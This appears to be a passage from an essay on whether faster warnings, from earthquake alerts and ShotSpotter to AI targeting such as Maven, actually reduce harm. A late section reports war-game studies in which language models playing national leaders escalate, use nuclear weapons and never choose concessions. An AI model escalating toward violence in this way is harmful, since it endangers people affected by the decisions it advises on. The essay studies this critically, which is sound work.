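A missed alert can matter much more. Google's earthquake warning system, which uses the motion sensors in Android phones, badly underestimated the first earthquake that hit Turkey in February 2023. Google acknowledged in 2025 that the system had sent its most urgent alert to only 469 people, when about 10 million were close enough to need it. The earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey and Syria. It is hard to say how many of them a correct alert would have saved, since most people were asleep and few can get out of a collapsing building in half a minute.

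A fast but wrong estimate can also put people at risk. Japan's weather agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the 2011 earthquake, but it had underestimated the earthquake's size. It forecast waves of 3 metres for the coast of Iwate, where many exceeded 10. The agency raised the forecast about 25 minutes later, but by then power cuts had made the new warning hard to receive, and some people had probably decided that their sea wall was high enough. About 18,000 people died or went missing, most of them because of the tsunami. For very large earthquakes, the agency now leaves heights out of the first warning and describes the wave only as huge. People need to know within minutes that they should run, but they can learn the exact height later.

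### Floods and early cash

Floods usually allow more warning time, and AI has increased it. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) tested a Google model on rivers around the world. The model's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's estimates for the same day. This should help most in poor countries, where many rivers have no gauges. But the test measured only how well the model predicted floods, not whether anyone moved their family or livestock in time.

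Faster warnings often fail to reduce harm because officials are slow to pass them on. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red alert for Valencia at 7:36 a.m. The regional government didn't send its emergency alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m., when many streets were already under water. More than 220 people died in the region. Officials already had twelve and a half hours between the two alerts, so an earlier forecast would have added little.

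Governments and aid agencies can also use a forecast to send money before a flood. In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh as a severe flood approached. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later.

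This is good evidence that the money helped, but weaker evidence that paying it early mattered. The main comparison is between households that received cash and households that did not, and the same $53 might have done nearly as much good two weeks later. To isolate the effect of speed, an agency would have to give every household the same amount and randomly choose which ones get it before the flood and which get it after.

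Togo used AI to decide whom to pay during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had no register of poor households, and surveying everyone's income would have taken too long. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images to find the poorest areas. A model trained on a phone survey then estimated each applicant's poverty from patterns in their calls and texts. People applied and received the money by phone, without having to visit an office.

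Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that this method wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government was considering, which would have paid people according to where they lived. It left out 9–35% more than a full social register would have, but Togo had no such register. The method also required a SIM card and a voter card, so it excluded people without them, who are likely to be among the poorest. For an emergency payment this was probably a reasonable choice, because prompt aid that misses some people does more good than perfectly targeted aid a year later. The argument weakens as the emergency passes and the government has time to build the register.

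### Epidemics

Acting early helps more against infectious disease than against almost any other threat. If infections double every three days, acting one day earlier means about 21% fewer people are infected when the measures take effect. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States and estimated that the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about half the deaths recorded by early May. The size of that estimate depends on their model, but there is little doubt that earlier restrictions would have reduced deaths.

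An earlier warning reduces harm only if it leads to earlier action. On 30 and 31 December 2019, two automated systems, HealthMap and BlueDot, picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. People at ProMED, a disease-reporting network, noticed the reports at almost the same time, and the World Health Organization (WHO) knew by 31 December. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and most Western governments waited until March to impose restrictions. Any lead the software had over human readers was a matter of hours, which is small compared with the weeks governments then took to decide.

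Some of that delay was reasonable, because in early January nobody knew how easily the disease spread. Most clusters of pneumonia don't become epidemics, and a government that closed its airports for each one would soon lose public support. To determine how easily a new disease spreads, laboratories have to identify the virus and investigators have to find out who infected whom, which an algorithm can't do by reading news reports.

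Automated surveillance has also raised false alarms. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate flu levels in the United States about two weeks ahead of official reports. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and that in one season it predicted more than twice the actual share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. Newer models are far better at interpreting text, but they still infer illness from what people write and search for, which changes when people are frightened.

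Evaluations of outbreak software tend to take a known epidemic and measure how early the system could have flagged it. This favours the software because it leaves out false alarms and assumes that officials would have believed the correct one. A better test would track every alarm from the time it was issued and record when somebody investigated it and what they did.

Bochner and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly five countries detected, reported and responded to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies, though they didn't test AI. They used a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to complete the first response. Countries met the detection target in slightly over half of cases, the response target in slightly under half, and all three targets in about a quarter. Better detection would therefore have helped with some of these outbreaks,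 but in many of the others, health workers knew about the outbreak and still couldn't complete the first response within a week.

### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter is a good test of the value of speed because it automates one early step and leaves the rest of policing unchanged. Microphones on buildings and lampposts record loud bangs. Software identifies likely gunshots and works out their location from when the sound reached each microphone. A person at the company then listens to the recording and alerts the police, usually within a minute. In Kansas City, these alerts came on average 93 seconds before the first emergency call about the same shots.

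The system also reports gunfire that nobody calls about. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) examines a year-long pilot in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. Police received 1,447 reports of gunfire there, and 57% of them came from ShotSpotter alone. Officers confirmed a shooting in only 9% of those cases, but the rest weren't necessarily false alarms, because a shooter can drive away and leave no casings.

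ShotSpotter was less useful for the most serious shootings. It produced alerts for 26 of the 52 shootings in which someone was hit, while residents reported 50 of them to 911. Some of the shootings it missed happened indoors, where the system isn't designed to work, but it missed eight because of equipment failure or human error. In Chicago, Type Investigations (2024) found that the system produced alerts for about 70% of shootings with victims in areas that had sensors.

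In the part of Durham covered by ShotSpotter, officers' median response time fell by 1.2 minutes compared with the rest of the city, to 5.5 minutes. Yet when residents had also called 911, Cook and Soliman found no evidence that the faster response led to more arrests, more witnesses or more evidence collected, which they call "somewhat surprising". One possible explanation is that a shooter who runs is gone in well under five minutes, so arriving after five and a half is not much better than arriving after seven. The arrests that ShotSpotter added came from shootings nobody had reported. Police made arrests in seven of those cases, six of them directly related to the shooting.

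Chicago had a much larger system, which grew from about three square miles in 2012 to more than 130 in 2018. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared each area that received sensors with a synthetic control, a mix of areas without sensors, weighted to match its earlier trends. It found no effect on fatal shootings, other shootings or serious gun crime, though police recovered more guns. In a summary of research on Chicago and Kansas City, Piza reports that the technology did not help police solve more gun crimes in either city.

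Results elsewhere vary. Connealy and colleagues cite studies in which gun assaults fell by 46% in Cincinnati and violent gun crime fell by 24% in Winston-Salem, but most of the research they review found no effect on crimes with confirmed victims. Deterrence is not the most obvious benefit of a faster response, because someone about to shoot another person is unlikely to be thinking about whether the police will arrive one minute sooner.

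### Does it save gunshot victims?

A faster response could still save people who have already been shot, because they can bleed to death in minutes. For an estimate published in September 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without ShotSpotter, where the neighbourhoods are likely to be similar. After the system went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors. With 2,124 shootings in the covered districts each year, that would mean about 85 lives saved a year.

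The researchers put the chance of this at "3-in-4", well short of the 95% confidence that social scientists usually ask for. The Chicago Tribune's editorial board was much less cautious in an editorial that the Star Tribune reprinted as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024). There is plenty of doubt, because cutting four points off an overall death rate of 17% is a very large effect for help arriving a minute or two sooner. The system can also only speed up help for the shootings it detects. If it detects 70% of them, the death rate among those victims would have to fall by nearly 6 points to produce the overall drop.

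In Durham in July 2023, officers reached a man with life-threatening injuries less than four minutes after the shooting and stopped the bleeding, and he survived. Somebody called 911 only 47 seconds after the first ShotSpotter alert, so it is unclear whether the alert saved him. If it did, that is one life saved in 26 alerted shootings, close to the Chicago estimate of four in 100, though a single case is weak evidence.

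Still, a one-year contract in Durham cost about $225,000, including the link to the dispatch system. Chicago paid around $10 million a year. If the system has even a fair chance of saving dozens of people, the price looks low, unless the system harms somebody else.

### What happened to the other emergency calls?

Chicago treated every ShotSpotter gunshot alert as a top-priority call and required officers to search the area within 25 metres of the reported location. It dispatched officers to about 70 alerts a day. Each investigation took roughly 20 minutes and usually involved more than three officers, so the alerts used about 75 hours of police time daily.

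Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts received the system, at different times. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) compares how emergency responses changed in districts that had just received it and in those that hadn't. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

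The 2023 draft *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* estimates that ShotSpotter delayed dispatch to top-priority calls by about one minute and arrival by nearly two. Arrests in domestic battery cases fell by 14%. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and when there were more alerts, as we would expect if the alerts left fewer officers available for other calls. About 45% of arrival times are missing from the city's data, but the dispatch times are complete and show the same pattern. The draft also reports some sign that fewer gun-related calls ended with an injured victim, so ShotSpotter may have helped one group of callers by diverting officers from another.

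Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, which allowed a rough test of the effect of removing it. The University of Chicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that top-priority responses became 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that lost their sensors. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objected that this compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls. The objection is correct, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which mostly removes the effect of the seasons. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster in the former ShotSpotter areas and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. The difference, about a minute and a quarter, is close to what Topper and Ferrazares would predict, though other changes in those neighbourhoods could also explain it.

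City Journal makes another argument, that ShotSpotter was too small a part of police work to matter much. In 2024 Chicago had 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month with no matching 911 call, beside 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls. This underestimates how queues behave. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that officers are busy. If they are busy 80% of the time and alerts add 5% to their work, u rises to 84% and the average wait rises by 31%. Chicago's dispatch system is more complicated than that, but a small extra load can cause long delays in a department with few officers to spare. In Durham, where the alerts added only about 2% to deployments of the same priority, Cook and Soliman regarded the cost to other police work as real but not large.

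In the year after the shutdown, violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicides by 32.1% in the areas ShotSpotter had covered. Neither figure is strong evidence about ShotSpotter's effect, because murder was falling across the country.

To decide whether the system protected people overall, Chicago would need to know how much harm the slower responses did. If half of 40,000 top-priority calls a month came from the covered districts, they would total 240,000 a year. One extra death per 2,800 of those calls would cancel out the 85 lives saved. That rate seems high for a two-minute delay, but many of these calls involve life-threatening emergencies, and the estimate of 85 lives is uncertain. The city could have reduced the harm by sending one car instead of two when the sensors detected only one or two shots. Cook and Soliman suggest this for Durham, where such alerts were especially unlikely to lead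 to a confirmed shooting.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition speeds up police searches for people on a watchlist. A camera scans the faces of passers-by, and software compares each one with the list. When it finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

London's police force has used live facial recognition more than most forces. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. The force then tried fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, for six months. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the number of faces scanned, and UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the number of arrests.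 Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) describes a five-month trial that police in Western Australia finished at the end of October. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Faces scanned per arrest |
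|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 | About 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 1 | About 2,700 |
| Western Australia, five months of 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 9 | About 11,300 |
| London rail police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 | No arrests |

Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives Western Australia an error rate of 0.00065%. This figure will be tiny for any usable system, because almost everyone who walks past isn't on the watchlist and doesn't resemble anybody who is. An officer who receives an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports 292 alerts, so the nine false ones make up 3.08%. That is still good, since about 97% of alerts were correct, compared with 1% in the earlier example of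 a rare threat. Neither rate measures how many wanted people the cameras missed.

The direct harm from false alerts also seems small so far. In London, officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In Western Australia, every false alert led to an encounter with police, but none led to an arrest. These figures depend on officers checking the match before they act. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. It also objects to scanning people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", a harm that error rates don't measure.

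Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people about 1% of the time. A watchlist with a high proportion of Black people could produce the same pattern, and the same harm to those wrongly stopped, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who looks like them.

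Arrests are closer to an outcome than response times, but they don't measure how much crime the police prevented. More than half of the useful alerts in Western Australia seem to have led to something other than an arrest, mostly contact with registered sex offenders. Police in Croydon reported that crime fell 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell 21%. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. A force could find out fairly easily by choosing at random which busy high streets get cameras first.

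Even so, facial recognition probably removes a real bottleneck in policing, the time it takes to find wanted people. At London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, cameras picked out a man wanted by the courts since October 2015. The police already had a reason to arrest him and officers ready to do it, but they hadn't found him in almost ten years.

### Correct alarms that nobody acts on

The tax department that was slow to act on correct flags for fraudulent firms was in an Indian state and was part of an experiment. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained the model on several years of tax returns, then withheld some firms at random from inspection, which let them see what happened to suspicious firms that nobody visited.

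Inspections prompted by the model did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. A simple count of the fraudulent firms found would have made the project look successful.

Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons: difficulty fitting the model into the department's existing systems, and selection bias. Selection bias can arise when the cases that a model learns from, or that officials choose to pursue, differ from the cases where using it would change the result. A faster or more accurate model would not fix either problem.

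### When speed was the constraint

The most convincing evidence that speed protected people comes from cases where harm was seconds away and an easy action was ready, as with the bullet trains. Speed also helped when a quick, imperfect method replaced one that would have taken months, as in Togo. In London, faster searching helped the police because officers were waiting beside the camera.

In Valencia and in the first weeks of COVID-19, the information came early enough, but governments were slow to decide. The Indian tax department did not make decisions reliably, even with a correct list. Chicago's police responded to the alerts quickly, but they used officers whom other callers needed. Those callers waited longer, which offset part of the time saved for gunshot victims.

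An agency can find out which of these situations it is in before it buys anything. It could trace what officials did, and when, in response to each correct warning it received last year, whatever its source. If officials left most of those warnings unread or unanswered, the agency should spend its money on the people and procedures needed to act on warnings.

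## What does speed do to decisions about war?

A missile skimming over the sea may give a ship's crew less than a minute's warning, so since the 1980s navies have let automatic guns fire at incoming missiles without waiting for human approval. As with the bullet trains, the harm is seconds away and the response is prepared in advance. Armed forces now want speed for much harder decisions, such as which buildings to bomb, and their opponents are speeding up too.

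### Why armed forces want faster decisions

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". If these steps take hours, a mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away before anyone hits it. In March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials saw another advantage in continuous strikes, which stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

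Armed forces also collect more information than they can review. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded video around the clock, and some of it was never watched. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Project Maven began in 2017 with software for sorting drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. In 2024 the version used in the Middle East used 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, taking account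 of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Maven also includes a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude until the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

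### How much faster, and how accurate?

In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous official says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Even if these figures are roughly right, they don't measure how often the targets are correct.

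The public figures on accuracy are much less impressive, though they are old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, while Maven identified about 60%, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in Iran.

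The system helped the United States attack a lot of targets there. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. If 20 people had checked the first day's targets in one eight-hour shift, each target would have received less than ten minutes of one person's time. The military had more people than that and probably chose many of the targets before the war, so this isn't an estimate of the real checking time. But it shows how a small staff that produces targets as fast as a large one can have too little time to check them.

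The number of mistakes depends on volume as well as accuracy:

expected mistaken strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are mistaken

A force that makes 1,300 strikes and gets 1% of them wrong makes 13 mistakes. If it makes 13,000 strikes instead, its error rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep mistakes at 13. Faster strikes could still reduce the total harm by ending a war sooner or destroying weapons before the enemy fires them, but I know of no study that measures this for Maven.

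### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) gives a total of 123. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found officers had set the target coordinates using outdated intelligence.

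How much AI contributed to the school strike is still unclear. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources.

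The evidence that haste contributed is stronger. CNN's sources said the targeting platform contained warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). These accounts are anonymous, and the Pentagon was still withholding its report in October. If they are right, the warnings were correct and commanders chose to go ahead despite them.

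Commanders probably had little reason to hurry over this building. Unlike a missile launcher, it couldn't drive away, and it had been a school for years. They could have delayed strikes on every fixed site with an old file until somebody looked at a recent photograph. They would have lost some of the surprise of a large first strike, but they could still have hit the launchers and radars that might move or shoot back.

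Better software might also have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the systems involved didn't share information and the note went unseen. A program could compare every site on a target list with recent images and every analyst's notes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That is a sensible use of AI, but another warning will help only if it is harder for commanders to ignore than the earlier ones were.

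### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough comparison over a longer period. The Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars's minimum estimate of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

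Much of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. If the software had made strikes more precise and nothing else had changed, we would expect that toll to have fallen.

But a lot else had changed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules on strikes applied. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, therefore claims only that there is no evidence the system reduced harm. That seems right, and the same figures don't show that Maven increased harm.

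### How two fast systems could escalate

If both sides have fast systems, each system responds to data about the other side's moves. Suppose a drone shifts position to get a better view, and the opposing system classes this as preparation for an attack and puts its missile batteries on high alert. The first system detects the alert and recommends striking the batteries before they can fire. Each response may look reasonable to the side that makes it, but together they could lead to what the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a "flash war".

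Speed is dangerous when each side tends to hit back harder, because more exchanges take place before a person can intervene. If each side answers the last blow with one that is 10% stronger, the blows double in strength after about seven exchanges. At one exchange a day, leaders have about a week to telephone each other before that happens, but at one every ten seconds they have about 70 seconds. If each answer is instead 10% weaker than the last blow, the fighting dies down, and faster systems end it sooner.

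Fear of the other side's speed can also make people give up control before any fighting starts. A general who expects to lose everything in the first two minutes has a reason to let software respond without human approval. The opponent sees this and does the same, although both would be safer if neither did.

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have already had an accident of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9% below its previous close, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators traced the fall to an investment fund selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts on the later value of shares. The fund's program sold at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made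 the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, long enough for selling to ease and buyers to return. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Even if every program followed its instructions correctly, their combined effect could still cause the crash.

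The analogy works for the feedback between programs but not for the recovery. Markets have circuit breakers and a common regulator that can stop all traders at once and examine their records afterwards. No authority can impose a five-second pause on two armies, and nobody can cancel a missile strike that hit the wrong building. Rival armies also hide how their systems work, so neither can test how the two systems will interact.

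On the other hand, trading programs buy and sell by themselves, while systems such as Maven mostly make recommendations that people approve. This makes a flash war less likely for now, provided those people have time to refuse. A country can also limit its own forces without an agreement. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could stop a faulty targeting process from repeating a mistake, but it would not prevent the first one.

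### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were unusually bad because three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

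Petrov made his decision before the delay had produced any new evidence, though people often tell this story as proof that human delay prevents nuclear war. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system because he knew it was new. The warning software could not take either point into account. A programmer could have added a rule about small attacks, but only by anticipating the problem.

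The delay also gave Soviet ground radar time to check the satellite alarm. The radar could detect missiles only once they came over the horizon, and after some minutes it had found none. If the system had passed the alarm straight to a launch computer, that evidence would have arrived too late.

The earlier rule for acting without waiting, p > C / (C + L), shows why waiting was right even though Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. C, the harm from acting on a false alarm, was a nuclear war that would kill tens of millions. L, the extra loss from waiting if the alarm was true, was much smaller than the damage from the incoming missiles, because launching in reply wouldn't have stopped them. Waiting risked losing some Soviet missiles on the ground, but others were in submarines. If C was 100 times L, Soviet leaders needed to be more than 99% sure before launching.

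We can't be certain that Petrov prevented a war. His job was to report, and his superiors might also have doubted an attack by five missiles or waited for radar to confirm it. But Petrov thought his colleagues would have passed the alarm on as real, so keeping a person in the chain doesn't guarantee good judgement.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with real crises, so they have language models play national leaders in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early study. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of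 GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led rival nuclear powers through crises over alliances, resources, regime survival and fear of a first strike.

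On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

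| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely calmed the conflict, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

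The result most relevant to speed is that GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, sometimes by attacking on the last turn. An agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it so cautious that it was weak.

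The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios. A crisis over a regime's survival may provoke extreme choices even without a deadline. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, a researcher would have to run the same crisis many times and change only the time limit.

### What can war games show?

The percentages are poor estimates of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game to win. Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser, while both sides can lose a real nuclear war. The samples are also small. Claude's 0% comes from about 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. A model that started an all-out war in nearly one game in five would still have about a 5% chance of playing 14 games without starting one.

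Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This suggests that the game format alone doesn't explain the models' aggression, although the experts didn't face real consequences either.

The models' behaviour also depends on their instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier war game with two simple, non-technical changes and found substantially less escalation. It argues that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. I think an armed force could make its AI adviser more cautious fairly easily, but an ordinary change of wording, or a deadline whose effect nobody had tested, could undo that caution.

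War games are therefore better for finding ways a system can fail than for estimating how often it will. They also resemble realistic uses of AI, even though no government proposes to let a chatbot launch missiles. A tired official may ask a chatbot for five options, and if none is a concession, the official may not think of making one.

### Can faster information calm a crisis?

Speed can help prevent wars as well as hit targets, because doubt and delay can cause wars. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a way out. Either side could have attacked in the meantime. The next year the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

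Fast checks have stopped false alarms as well. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack after somebody fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers identified the false alarm within minutes by checking data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. AI could make such comparisons faster and across more sensors, and might have shown Petrov that the five bright spots lined up with the sun.

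The time saved could go to the people making the decision:

time to decide = warning time − time to assess the warning − time to send an order

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If assessment takes ten minutes and sending an order takes five, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Cutting assessment to one minute would give them 24. This extra time is probably the best argument for AI in nuclear warning, but only if governments use it to deliberate. The gain disappears if they launch sooner instead, or if the enemy deploys faster missiles.

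The subject of the information also matters. Learning that the enemy has not launched removes a reason to attack, but learning exactly where it keeps its mobile missiles and submarines may create one, because a first strike could then succeed. A country that fears losing those weapons has more to lose by waiting, so L rises and it needs less certainty before it launches. The same advance in detection could therefore prevent a mistaken launch in one crisis and encourage a deliberate one in another. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks.

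### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Some of the main nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the next month makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that positive human action is required to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Russia joined neither international statement.

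These commitments are useful, but they are broad and hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't easily tell from outside whether a person or a program produced the assessment on a president's screen. The 2024 statement also covers only the final decision. A president could make that decision personally in four minutes, using a warning, options and a recommendation that all came from one AI system. Petrov could disagree with the computer because he knew things that hadn't come from it, but a president in that position might have no independent information.

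The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now have to turn the principle into operational safeguards. The Minab strike suggests why, since American officers supposedly review every target. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval might not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A government could require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, keep AI out of the systems that send launch orders, and regularly test whether officers reject false alarms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems, which requires no treaty.

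However, some governments may want to keep automation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because a leader has less chance to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) develops the argument that AI could make such threats more effective. A leader might accept a higher risk of accidental war to frighten an enemy more.

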